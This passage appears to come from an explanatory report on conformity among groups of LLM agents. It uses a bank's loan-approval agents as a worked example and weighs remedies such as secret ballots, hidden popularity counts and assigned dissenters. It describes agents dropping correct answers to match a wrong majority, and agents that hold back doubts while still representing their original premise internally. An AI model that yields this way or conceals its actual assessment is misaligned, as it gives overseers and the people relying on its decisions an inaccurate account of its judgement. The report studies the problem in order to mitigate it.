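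The other change was to ask the model to double-check its answer. Llama 3's independence rose to 68.5%, but Qwen2's hardly changed. The share of right answers that Qwen2 lost when a previously reliable group was wrong rose from 30.5% to 45.0%, because it often replaced its own answer with the majority's when double-checking. A bank would have to test such a prompt, or either of the two strategies proposed in *GILCID*, on its own model before relying on it.

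Hiding popularity counts removes the signal that starts a herd. In the song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, showing the counts made recommendations more unequal in all 13 models when the most popular songs came first, and in 12 when the order was random. Reasoning doesn't replace the need to hide the counts, since DeepSeek-R1 mentioned popularity in every recorded chain of reasoning. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 didn't help either. But hiding the counts also removes a useful clue when earlier choices reflect careful inspection, especially if agents can't read every application themselves.

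The evidence for assigning a dissenter is weaker than the practice's reputation suggests. One correct ally helped the students in Asch's experiments resist the majority, but often fails to help models do so. Li and colleagues studied groups whose members held different facts. Cooperative agents tended to seek agreement instead of information. More contradiction brought out more views but made it harder for the group to reach a decision.

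Giving more weight to trusted or confident agents is risky. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, conformity to a wrong majority rose from 13.3% to 19.6% when the prompt labelled its members "safety-aligned". *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) warns that filtering answers by confidence can worsen blind conformity, because measures of confidence are unreliable. *Recovering Agentic Sovereignty* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the probabilities from which the model picks each word, and reports accuracy gains of up to 30.75%. The method doesn't make a weak model more capable, and a bank could use it only with a model whose word probabilities it can change.

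### The bakery's loan again

Which of these remedies would have stopped the bank's five agents from approving the bakery's loan depends on why they approved it.

If all five agents had learned to overlook the danger of relying on one customer, a vote before discussion would have been unanimous for approval. Debate would probably have changed little, since no agent would have raised the hotel's contract. *Silent Dissent* (2026) notes that debate tends to settle on the majority's view even when that view is a shared mistake. Adding a different model would have helped only if it noticed the letter. Having the agents reason first would have helped only if it led them to connect the letter with the hotel's share of sales. The surest remedy is still the rule that flags any firm with one dominant customer.

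If the agents conformed, counting their first verdicts would have helped a great deal. In the earlier invented example, an agent working alone approves the loan in 30% of runs. Five such agents voting separately would produce a majority for approval only 16% of the time. If each agent reasoned before voting, the figure might fall further, though no experiment described here tested this on loans.

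If the order of voting was to blame, a simultaneous vote would have worked as long as the last three agents would each have refused, outvoting the two mistaken approvals. But if only the third agent had the hotel's letter, which was the decisive evidence, a simultaneous vote would have gone four to one for approval. In that case the bank needs the agents to discuss the claim, or at least share their documents, before voting. The other agents can also check the letter, whereas a bare vote gives them nothing to check.

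A secret final ballot is the natural remedy if some agents have held back doubts. Most models in the fruit vote conformed less when the ballot was secret, but nobody has shown that the same holds for a decision with a right answer. Reading the doubts directly from a model's internal activity is not yet a practical alternative. *Silent Dissent* reports that agents that yield can still represent the premise behind their original answer. But in its first test, which looked for the answer itself when agents had to report a different letter, its method never ranked the agent's own letter first in 1,000 cases. A secret ballot is much simpler, and it loses little useful agreement because the agents can still read one another's reasons before they vote.
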